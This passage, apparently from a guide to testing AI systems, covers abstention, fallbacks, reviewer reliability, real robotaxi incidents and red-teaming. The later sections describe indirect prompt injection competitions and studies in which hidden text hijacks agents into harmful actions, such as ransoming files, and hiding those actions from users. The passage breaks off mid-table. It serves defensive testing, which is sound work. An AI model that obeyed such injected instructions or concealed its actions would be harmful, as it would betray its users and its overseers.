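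### Training a model to fall back

Changing the reward is harder in training than in an exam. Arora and colleagues gave models 1 point for success, 0 for an error and c points for a fallback, so an attempt was worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeded c. In one test, a small neural network had to solve a maze or retreat to an easily reached safe square. With standard training, the network almost never retreated when c was 0.1, but it always retreated and stopped solving mazes when c was 0.3 or more.

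Standard training learns by comparing outcomes. Once a model almost always falls back, it has hardly any successes to compare with, and the pressure to change disappears. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c) × ln P(success) + c × ln(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model scored on the logarithm of its success probability can still raise its score substantially by improving slightly, even when it almost never succeeds.

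Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, using prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. On problems from AIME, an American school competition, the error rate was 79.1% when the prompt told the model to always attempt an answer and 8.9% with the most cautious prompt. The share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. But the cautious model must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems, so the result is good only for someone who can send those problems elsewhere.

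Arora and colleagues tested the method on Minesweeper, where moves are irreversible and uncovering a mine ends the game. The fallback was to stay alive without clearing the board. A model trained only to win cleared 67.4% of boards and hit a mine on 17.0%. With c at 0.5, a model cleared 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%. The model trained only to win made most of its errors late in the game, when a risky move was its only remaining chance of a reward. The researchers suspect that learning to play safely led the other model to positions that were easier to win from. They haven't tried the method on coding agents or long tasks, where a fallback would be more complicated.

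### How often models abstain when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises or no known answer, and others leave out something essential, such as the weight of a dog whose owner asks how much medicine to give at 5 mg per kilogram. The researchers also made unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting the information before the final question.

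Across 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining, or declining to give a definite answer. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. Instructions that described when to abstain helped. A small language model classified the responses as abstentions or answers, and it matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

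Models may decide whether to abstain based partly on the weaker of two confidence signals. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence helped predict when it would abstain, even after they accounted for its token probabilities. But stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Newer tests show clear but uneven progress. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), models had to answer from a given passage or say that it didn't contain the answer. Leading models wrongly answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 28.9% to 51.1% for open-weight models without extra training for the task. Gemini matched the reference answer on 283 more answerable questions than Claude but also answered 138 more unanswerable ones. Gemini therefore scored higher overall, but Claude would be the better choice if an unsupported answer is more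 than about twice as bad as a missed one. Some of Claude's misses may have been correct answers worded differently from the reference.

A system has more difficulty recognising that it lacks knowledge when no passage shows where that knowledge ends. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The answers to 300 of them depended on features that appeared after both the models' training and the documents they could search. One question asked how much protection copper horse armour gives. Llama 3.3 70B, without documents, invented a figure. Qwen3 32B replied that the item didn't exist and therefore gave no protection.

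| | No documents | One search | Up to two more searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions on which models admitted not knowing | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

The extra searches barely improved accuracy and made models abstain less often, perhaps because they returned more passages that looked relevant. Larger models were more accurate, but neither size nor release date was clearly related to abstention. Letting a model reason before answering, without documents, significantly reduced abstention in 8 of 13 models and increased it in none. Much of that drop came from models denying that an item existed. Thakur and colleagues count these denials as failures, and their findings on reasoning change if denials count as abstentions. They also didn't warn the models that the game might contain newer items, so a prompt that does might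 help.

The strongest current models know far more than earlier ones, which reduces the need to abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark of difficult factual questions run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At launch, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, even though the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy.

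Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it must have given wrong answers to about 12%, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Two Gemini 4 models gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they didn't get right, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters did so for 8%. Fable's net score is still the highest because it answers so many questions correctly. But if each error deducted nine points, as in an exam with a 90% confidence threshold, the same answers would score about −29. A company that can't tolerate errors should therefore look at the rate of wrong answers separately and test whether the model abstains more when told the penalty.

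### Who pays for too much abstention

A system can always avoid errors by attempting fewer tasks. Thakur and colleagues tested three models specifically trained to abstain. One abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before the training, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. None of the three clearly achieved a better trade-off between these two rates than ordinary models.

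The result looks worse with a realistic mix of questions. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 questions a help desk receives have an answer in its documents. At those rates, the specially trained model would decline about 536 answerable questions. In return, it would correctly decline about 27 more of the 50 unanswerable questions than it would have before that training.

An unnecessary refusal usually harms the person who asked. A company pays when its own staff take over a call, but it may not notice when a customer gives up. A company that compensates customers for wrong answers but not for refusals has a reason to set its confidence threshold too high, while a developer ranked by how many questions its system answers correctly has a reason to set it too low.

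A uniform threshold can also concentrate refusals on people the model already serves badly. Suppose a chatbot makes far more mistakes in Wolof than in English, and its confidence scores are poor at identifying them. If the company holds both languages to the same error rate, the chatbot will have to turn away most people who write in Wolof. Lowering the standard for Wolof would give these users more wrong answers, so the fairer remedy is to hire people who can answer in Wolof.

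A team can measure the harm from refusals by counting how many answerable questions the system refused for each group of users. It can also follow up with a sample of the people the system turned away to find out whether they phoned, got the answer elsewhere or gave up. The cost assigned to a refusal in Chow's rule should account for these outcomes.

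## Testing what happens after the fallback takes over

A chatbot that hands 30% of its questions to people has a deferral rate of 30%. That figure doesn't show how many of those questions were answered correctly, or how long customers waited for an answer. For this reason, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *READY or Not* that a deferral rate can't show whether a system is fit for use. A team also has to test whoever or whatever takes over the case.

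### Reviewers who make mistakes

Under the three-zone rule, the payment screener sent payments with a 2% to 60% chance of fraud to a reviewer, who was assumed to be always right. Suppose the reviewer misses 20% of frauds but never blocks a genuine payment. Each check costs $4 and each missed fraud costs $200, so if p is the probability of fraud, sending a payment to the reviewer costs an average of 4 + 0.2 × 200p, or 4 + 40p, dollars. Approving the payment without a check still costs an average of 200p dollars, and blocking it still costs 10 − 10p.

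Checking is cheaper than approving when

4 + 40p < 200p, so p > 4/160 = 2.5%

and cheaper than blocking when

4 + 40p < 10 − 10p, so p < 6/50 = 12%

The range worth checking therefore shrinks from 2%–60% to 2.5%–12%. The upper limit moves much further than the lower one because blocking stops every fraud and the reviewer misses a fifth of them.

| Probability of fraud | Approve | Check, perfect reviewer | Check, reviewer who misses 20% | Block |
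|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.80 | $9.80 |
| 4.8% | $9.52 | $4.00 | $5.90 | $9.52 |
| 12% | $24.00 | $4.00 | $8.80 | $8.80 |
| 30% | $60.00 | $4.00 | $16.00 | $7.00 |

A company that kept the old range would send a payment with a 30% chance of fraud to the reviewer, at an average cost of $16, when it could block the payment for $7.

If a reviewer misses a share m of frauds, a payment is worth checking when its probability of fraud is between 2% ÷ (1 − m) and 6 ÷ (10 + 200m). These limits meet when m is about 58%. Above that, no payment is worth checking, even though the reviewer may still catch four frauds in ten. Blocking genuine payments by mistake also narrows the range. If a reviewer misses 20% of frauds and blocks 10% of genuine payments, only payments with a fraud probability between about 3.1% and 10.2% are worth checking.

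### Two agents with almost the same accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues' framework, READY, scores an agent and its reviewers together:

reliability = share handled alone × accuracy on those cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The researchers tried the method on audits of hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the patient's record, chose one of four verdicts (yes, no, too little data, or medically ambiguous) and stated its confidence. Sixteen systems each carried out 750 audits. The researchers used half of the audits to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. A person would review any verdict below the threshold. A system passed if the researchers could be 95% confident that its reliability was at least 76%.

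Working alone on the first half, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 passed when people reviewed 39.2% of its audits, while Sonnet 5 passed when they reviewed only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the audits that people didn't review, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

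No person reviewed any of these audits. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, then worked out how much worse the reviewers could be before each system failed. Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers got 67.7% right, while GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%. If reviewers got 75% right, only Sonnet 5 would pass.

The 90% success rate assumed for reviewers may well be too high, because the audits that reach them are probably harder than average for people too. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' success may depend on which cases the threshold selects, but they use the same 90% for every system.

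Assuming that reviewers are right 90% of the time also means that no system could exceed 90% reliability. To meet a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its audits to people. GLM-5.2, by contrast, sent only 10.9% of audits for review, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was too close to the target for a sample of 375 to show whether it met the target. Even perfect reviewers couldn't have fixed this, because they would have seen so few cases.

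Comparisons at a single target are approximate. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence ranked its answers better, but Qwen needed review for 61.9% of its answers and MiniMax for 33.9%. Qwen stated only a few different confidence levels, which left few possible thresholds, and the nearest one it could use was much stricter than the target required.

Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, and several of them also built the set of audits. None of the 16 systems is Scale AI's, but other researchers should still repeat the comparison, preferably with real reviewers.

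### A trial that followed the patients

A Swedish breast screening trial measured radiologists and software together. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, software gave each scan a risk score that determined how many radiologists would read it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist read scans with low or intermediate risk scores and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas on the scan.

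The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. They counted interval cancers, which screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This is the right outcome for testing a fallback, because a tumour that a single radiologist overlooked would eventually appear in the count.

| | With the software | Standard double reading |
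|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with the software was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept anything below 1.20, so the trial shows that the new arrangement is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. The improvement in cancer detection at screening was statistically significant.

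Radiologists did less reading and found a larger share of the cancers, which is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole. But the trial didn't separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks on the scans, so a hospital that adopted only the score might not get the same result. The trial also provides no evidence for leaving low-risk scans to the software alone, since at least one radiologist read every scan.

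### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

People who see a machine's assessment may stop forming their own. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with and without advice from software. After two readings and a discussion, they found 81% of the cancers without the software and 75% with it. The advice helped them find 16 cancers they otherwise missed, but they missed 39 that they otherwise found.

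The radiologists raised far fewer false alarms with the software, correctly clearing 86% of the healthy scans instead of 67%. The software's developers had calibrated it for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. One plausible explanation is that the radiologists adopted the software's high threshold for raising an alarm, even though this set of scans contained far more cancer. Whether that made them worse readers overall depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm.

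The Swedish trial found the opposite effect on missed cancers, so the same kind of help can improve or harm a reviewer's work depending on how a hospital uses it. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. A team can't predict how well its reviewers will do with AI from how well they do without it.

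In the payment screener, every fraud in the checking range has a score of 12% or less, so a reviewer who sees "6% risk" next to a payment has a reason to approve it quickly. The team could hide the score from half of the reviewers for a month and compare how many frauds each half catches. If reviewers catch more without the score, the screen should show what was unusual about the payment instead of the score.

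### Reviewers with too much to do

Even excellent reviewers fail if cases arrive faster than they can deal with them. For one reviewer whose cases arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait before a case gets attention is

average wait = average time per case × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. If a case takes two minutes, the wait is two minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 18 minutes at 90% and 38 minutes at 95%. Above 100% the queue grows until the cases stop coming. A team that tests its reviewers on an average day may see no sign of this, because a single cause can trigger the fallback in hundreds of places at once.

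A fallback that relies on people can become overloaded when many systems need it at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up and some cars waited in the road.

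Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that some lights failed as early as noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose well above normal, and at 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer among the 829 cars that operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

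The delays still did harm. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the city's transportation authority, reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo's phone line for emergency crews was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43. A state law gave driverless car companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a line on which emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds.

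Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and says they worked in smaller power cuts. Waiting for an answer is a sensible fallback for one car at one junction, but it becomes a hazard when hundreds of cars do it in the same district. A simulation in which every light in a district went dark could have shown how many requests to expect. Waymo called the circumstances a novel challenge, but California often loses power, and the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), "This is not an edge case."

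Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests, and staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This is probably a better remedy than hiring alone, because staff can address hundreds of requests with one piece of information. Tests also need to include many cars at once, because a test of one car would not show how cars block each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stranded cars were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order.

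### Taking the wrong fallback

Another robotaxi company, Cruise, had the opposite problem two years earlier. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. About 0.05 seconds later, it began to pull over. It dragged her 20 feet before its slipping wheels triggered another fault response that stopped it. She survived with severe injuries.

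Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, says the car pulled over because its software misclassified the second collision as a side impact, having lost track of the pedestrian during the first. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact. The car asked remote staff for guidance but didn't wait for a reply. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen the pull-over rule because the city and the public had complained about its cars blocking traffic.

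The fallback ran as designed, but it relied on a wrong assessment of what had happened. Designers can allow for such errors by comparing how bad each mistake would be, as they would for any other threshold. If moving a car with a person trapped beneath it is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only when the chance that someone is there is below about 1 in 10,000. The software can't establish that the chance is that low when the car has just hit something it classified as a pedestrian.

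Ordinary test driving would almost never have revealed the fault. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, ruling out even the higher rate would take 30 million miles without such a collision. But Cruise made its estimate within about three weeks of the accident, using old driving data and simulations, and it could have run simulations beforehand. A tester could have deleted the pedestrian from the car's tracking after a simulated impact and checked whether the car stayed still. According to Koopman, staff at first called the scenario an "insane hypothetical", but he considers it quite foreseeable that a collision will throw a pedestrian into the next lane.

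A system can also fail to take the fallback. In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that choose from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer's request to a particular department. One option, "Other", is the fallback for anything the regular options don't cover. Their Paired Fallback Robustness test gives a model the same input four times, always with 15 regular options and one fallback. The right category has its own option in two of the trials and falls under "Other" in the remaining two. The researchers describe the fallback in two equivalent ways, either by listing what it covers or by saying that it covers everything except the regular options.

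The pairing prevents a model from scoring well by always or never choosing "Other". Four models with about 4 billion parameters were tested on three sets of questions. The share of inputs on which a model got all four versions right ranged from 18% to 81%.

A model called Intern often failed to send questions to the fallback even when it could recognise their category. In a separate test, it had correctly classified 329 of 500 questions by the type of answer they called for. On those 329, it chose the correct option 97.9% of the time when the right category had its own option, but only 23.1% of the time when the correct option was a fallback described by what it excluded.

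Telling a model the category didn't always help. When told the category, another model, JevK5, made no mistakes if the category had its own option, but it chose the fallback correctly only 71.1% of the time with one description and 14.8% with the other. On a different set of questions, its overall success rate at choosing the fallback differed by less than two percentage points between the descriptions, but a third of its individual choices changed, which a team comparing only the totals would have missed.

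The failures aren't universal. A model called Kev, given only the category without the question, handled more than 98% of one set correctly under both arrangements, and larger models than these may do better. A simple repair is to have the model name the category and use ordinary software to look up whether that category has its own option. For Intern, this raised the share of questions handled correctly under both arrangements from 21.0% to 65.8%. Most of the remaining errors must come from the classification itself, which the lookup can't fix.

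### How to test a fallback

A fail-safe plan like those the EU AI Act mentions is weak evidence of robustness until somebody has tested it. For the payment screener, a test could run as follows.

1. **Force the fallback.** Switch off the scoring service, first in a copy of the system and then for a small share of live payments. Remove the card's history in another run, and in a third supply a false reading, such as a wrong currency, since Cruise's fallback failed on wrong information rather than missing information. Record whether the right fallback starts and how long it takes. If a language model chooses the fallback, try several descriptions of the same rule and several positions on the list. JevK5's results changed greatly when "Other" moved from first place to eleventh.

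2. **Load it to its peak.** Suppose the busiest hour has 10,000 payments and the fallback holds every unscored payment above $500 for a person. If 5% of payments are that large, 500 reach the reviewers within the hour, which is as many as they can check in a day. The company needs a second rule for the overflow, such as asking the cardholder for a code, and should test that rule at the same load.

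3. **Score the deferred cases.** Add five disguised copies of known frauds to the reviewers' queue each day, with no real money attached. After 20 days they will have seen 100. If they miss 20 of them, the true miss rate is probably between 13% and 29%, and the upper limit of the checking range lies somewhere between about 9% and 17%. Follow up a sample of the payments they block as well, and count customers who gave up while they waited.

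4. **Check that people can see it.** The record of each payment should show that a fallback ran, what triggered it and how the case ended. A sudden rise in the number of fallbacks should alert somebody who has the authority to suspend the service. The same applies to a misuse filter that reroutes requests to another model.

5. **Return to normal.** Switch the scoring service back on while payments are still waiting. Check that the backlog doesn't overload it again, that the system doesn't charge a customer twice for a payment they retried, and that the card histories include payments made during the fault. Otherwise a thief's small test payments from that hour would be missing from the count.

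The planted frauds in the third step should stay rare, because people who expect to find something look harder and raise more alarms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists working without software read a set of scans in which half showed cancer. They found 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy scans. When the same scans had gone through ordinary screening, the original readers had found 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy scans. A test queue full of fraud would likewise make the reviewers seem better at catching it than they are.

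The fourth step is hard because a record can omit the important part. Cruise's car automatically sent its remote staff a video of the collision, but according to Koopman neither that clip nor a later one showed the dragging. Cruise at first classified the accident as minor. Cruise (2024) later published a law firm's investigation, which found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day. The company planned to show the full video but didn't point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended the company's permit three weeks later. A test should therefore include someone outside the team who has to work out from the record alone what the fallback did.

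The team should decide in advance who may restart the service and on what evidence. Waymo sent its cars back to their depots in waves and resumed service the next day, except in areas where the power was still off. A payment company could likewise restore automatic decisions for small payments first and hold large ones until it has compared a sample of new scores with those from before the fault.

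Some of these drills should involve the outsiders who would have to cope with a failure. Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. Staff who know the date of a drill will be ready for it, so a few drills should be unannounced. Those should run at a quiet hour and on a small share of traffic, to limit the harm if the fallback fails. The team should repeat the load test whenever traffic grows or the number of reviewers falls.

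## Testing for deliberate abuse

Most of the tests so far cover accidental failures, but an attacker chooses inputs that make the system fail. On an ordinary day, the payment screener approves 38 small test payments on stolen cards out of 100,000 payments, a failure rate of about 0.04%. A thief who notices that these payments get through will send only payments of this kind, and about 95% of them will succeed. With 1,000 stolen cards, that makes 950 missed frauds, which at $200 each cost $190,000, nearly five times what the company would lose on a normal day with no screener.

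How often a failure happens in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide once somebody profits from it. For a thief who wants money, an attack is worth making when

chance of success per try × gain from a success > cost of a try

If a stolen card number costs $1 and a working card yields $180, the thief makes money if more than 1 try in 180 succeeds. The company can lower the chance of success, make each try more expensive, or limit the number of tries.

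### When abuse testing is worth its cost

In abuse testing, or red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or serve a forbidden purpose. It is worth the money when someone gains from a failure, outsiders can reach the system, and its actions matter. The payment screener meets all three conditions. A tool that helps six employees sort photographs of bolts meets none, so ordinary testing is enough. A museum's chatbot that only gives opening hours is open to everyone, but an attacker could do little with it beyond embarrassing the museum, so it would probably be enough for two colleagues to spend an afternoon trying to misuse it.

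The second condition is easy to misjudge for agents. An agent that reads a manager's email has one user, but anyone who can email the manager can give it text to read. Hiding instructions in material that an agent reads is called indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking. The attacker's gain may be revenge, publicity or political influence rather than money.

### Describing the attacker

A test result means little without an attacker model, which states who is attacking, what they want, what they can see and how often they can try. For two of the systems in the running example, it could look like this:

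| | Payment screener | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | A thief with 1,000 stolen card numbers | A customer with a genuine account |
| **Aim** | To learn which cards work | A refund the company doesn't owe |
| **What they see** | Whether each payment goes through | Every reply, including reasons for refusal |
| **Tries** | Three per card, on as many cards as they have | Unlimited until someone closes the account |
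| **Success** | 20 working cards identified before an alert | Money leaves the company's account |

A thief who sees only approvals and refusals can still learn a lot about the screener. If it refuses every payment above some fixed amount between $1 and $5,000, the thief can find that amount to the nearest dollar in 13 tries. A test of the screener should therefore count how many probing payments get an answer before anyone notices, as well as how many frauds succeed. Limits per card won't help much against someone with 1,000 cards, so the company also needs to look for patterns across cards.

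Test designers often give attackers more help than they would have in real life. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. Attackers controlled one piece of text the agent would read. They saw the preceding conversation and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know so much, so the researchers call the competition's success rates an upper bound. The bound covers only single-turn attacks, because the attackers couldn't adapt to the agent's replies over a longer conversation.

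### Deciding what counts as a success

The success criterion for an attack should be specific enough that a tester and a developer can't disagree about the result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a scenario from a competition that year in which an agent sold insulin that the law capped at $35 a vial. An attack succeeded if the agent sold at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more.

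In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Ordinary software checked the action, and a language model scored the concealment from 0 to 10. Concealment matters because a user who learns what happened may still be able to limit the damage. The researchers based the pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

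Graders need testing too, because people paid for each success have a reason to fool the grader instead of the system. The 2025 competition used automated grading first and let participants appeal to experts at government AI institutes.

A success rate also depends on what testers count as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 271,588 attempts, but participants submitted only 67,634 of them for grading, and 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The researchers report the first figure, which counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure.

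### People, programs and bounties

The company Gray Swan ran the month-long 2025 competition with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers, offering $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour tested. Direct requests succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions, and instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. A company that tests only what its own customers type would therefore miss hidden instructions, the more dangerous form of attack.

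In Dziemian and colleagues' later competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of the families each came from a single person. A company that hires five testers may well not find anyone that skilled. Public competitions are more likely to attract such people, but participants choose their own targets, so some models and scenarios get more attention than others. The organisers gave the models random names to discourage participants from favouring particular ones.

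Programs can repeat the same test on every new version of a system. Anthropic uses a language model without safety training as an attacker, which can call the system under test up to 400 times. The attacker learns when a safeguard has blocked it and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation. Each task has a concrete goal that software can verify, and Anthropic runs the test eight times per model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model, and a better attacker can produce a very different one.

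A bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report. It can reach specialists the company wouldn't have thought to hire, and it can cover the finished product. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bounty, sponsored by several AI developers, on hijacking agents as people use them. But the organiser can't calculate a success rate without also recording failed attempts. The reward also has to compete with what a flaw is worth to a criminal. If a flaw in the payment screener would earn a thief $190,000, a $500 reward will attract only people who had no intention of stealing.

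### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 1% chance per try, 100 tries give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

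A report that a system "resists 99% of attacks" is incomplete unless it states how many tries the attacker had. The calculation is the same as for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, except that here the retries help the attacker.

Real tries usually aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the tries had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The difference is probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose half of a set of scenarios have a 10% chance of failing on each try and the other half never fail. The average failure rate is then 5% with one try, 33% with ten and 50% with 100, and more tries can't raise it above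 50%.

Extrapolating from one try can overstate the average danger while understating it for scenarios where the system can fail. Developers benefit more from knowing which scenarios those are than from having a more precise average.

Attackers also learn, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed than they would be if attempts were independent. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For several models, successes rose more sharply somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found a method that worked and reused it.

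Blocking an account after ten failed attempts limits how often one person can attack one system. It does nothing against an attacker who sends the same email to 1,000 people whose agents read their inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, about one of those agents would follow the email's instructions.

### Why fixed attack sets go stale

A fixed set of attacks makes it easy to compare one version of a system with the next, but developers fix the failures it reveals and attackers switch to new ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, measured how much difference new attacks can make. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released three months earlier. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks involving office work, travel,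 messaging and banking.

In each test, the agent came across text meant to divert it from a legitimate task to a harmful one. The strongest attack in the existing set succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the system.

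The model was the same in both measurements, so someone who read only the first would have thought it about seven times as safe against a determined attacker as it was.

CAISI also repeated attacks aimed at five harmful tasks, 25 times each, and average success rose from 57% on the first try to 80%. The 57% average doesn't show how the tasks differed in success rate or severity. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program deserved attention first because it was both highly damaging and often successful.

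The choice of attacks can also skew a fixed set. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all their models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a model much less resistant to attack, worked on Opus. A set built from attacks on weak models would make a strong model look invulnerable.

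For these reasons, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions in which people keep looking for new attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that Gray Swan repeated its hijacking competition several times in 2026.

### How system cards report success by number of tries

Some system cards, the documents in which developers publish their tests of new models, now state how attacks' success rate rises with the number of tries. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covered an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th try was 57.1%. Results also depended on the setting, and in a coding environment no attack succeeded in 200 tries.

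VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that only Anthropic's reported attack success rates for several numbers of tries. OpenAI's August 2026 update reported an average attack success rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol when attacks were hidden in outside material. That average alone doesn't determine an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The chance would be 98% if all scenarios were equally vulnerable and tries were independent, but still about 4% if attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never in the rest.

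Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports two kinds of test, one of which replays 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time with one attack attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the best of the other developers' models failed 9.2% of the time, and most failed between 24% and 53% of the time. The conditions may have differed somewhat, because Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other developers' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those include.

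The other kind uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts to its target. It had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the results for models that reason before acting, without the extra safeguards against hijacking:

| Model | Older attacker: successful tries | Older attacker: scenarios with a success | Stronger attacker: successful tries | Stronger attacker: scenarios with a success |
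|---|---|---|---|---|
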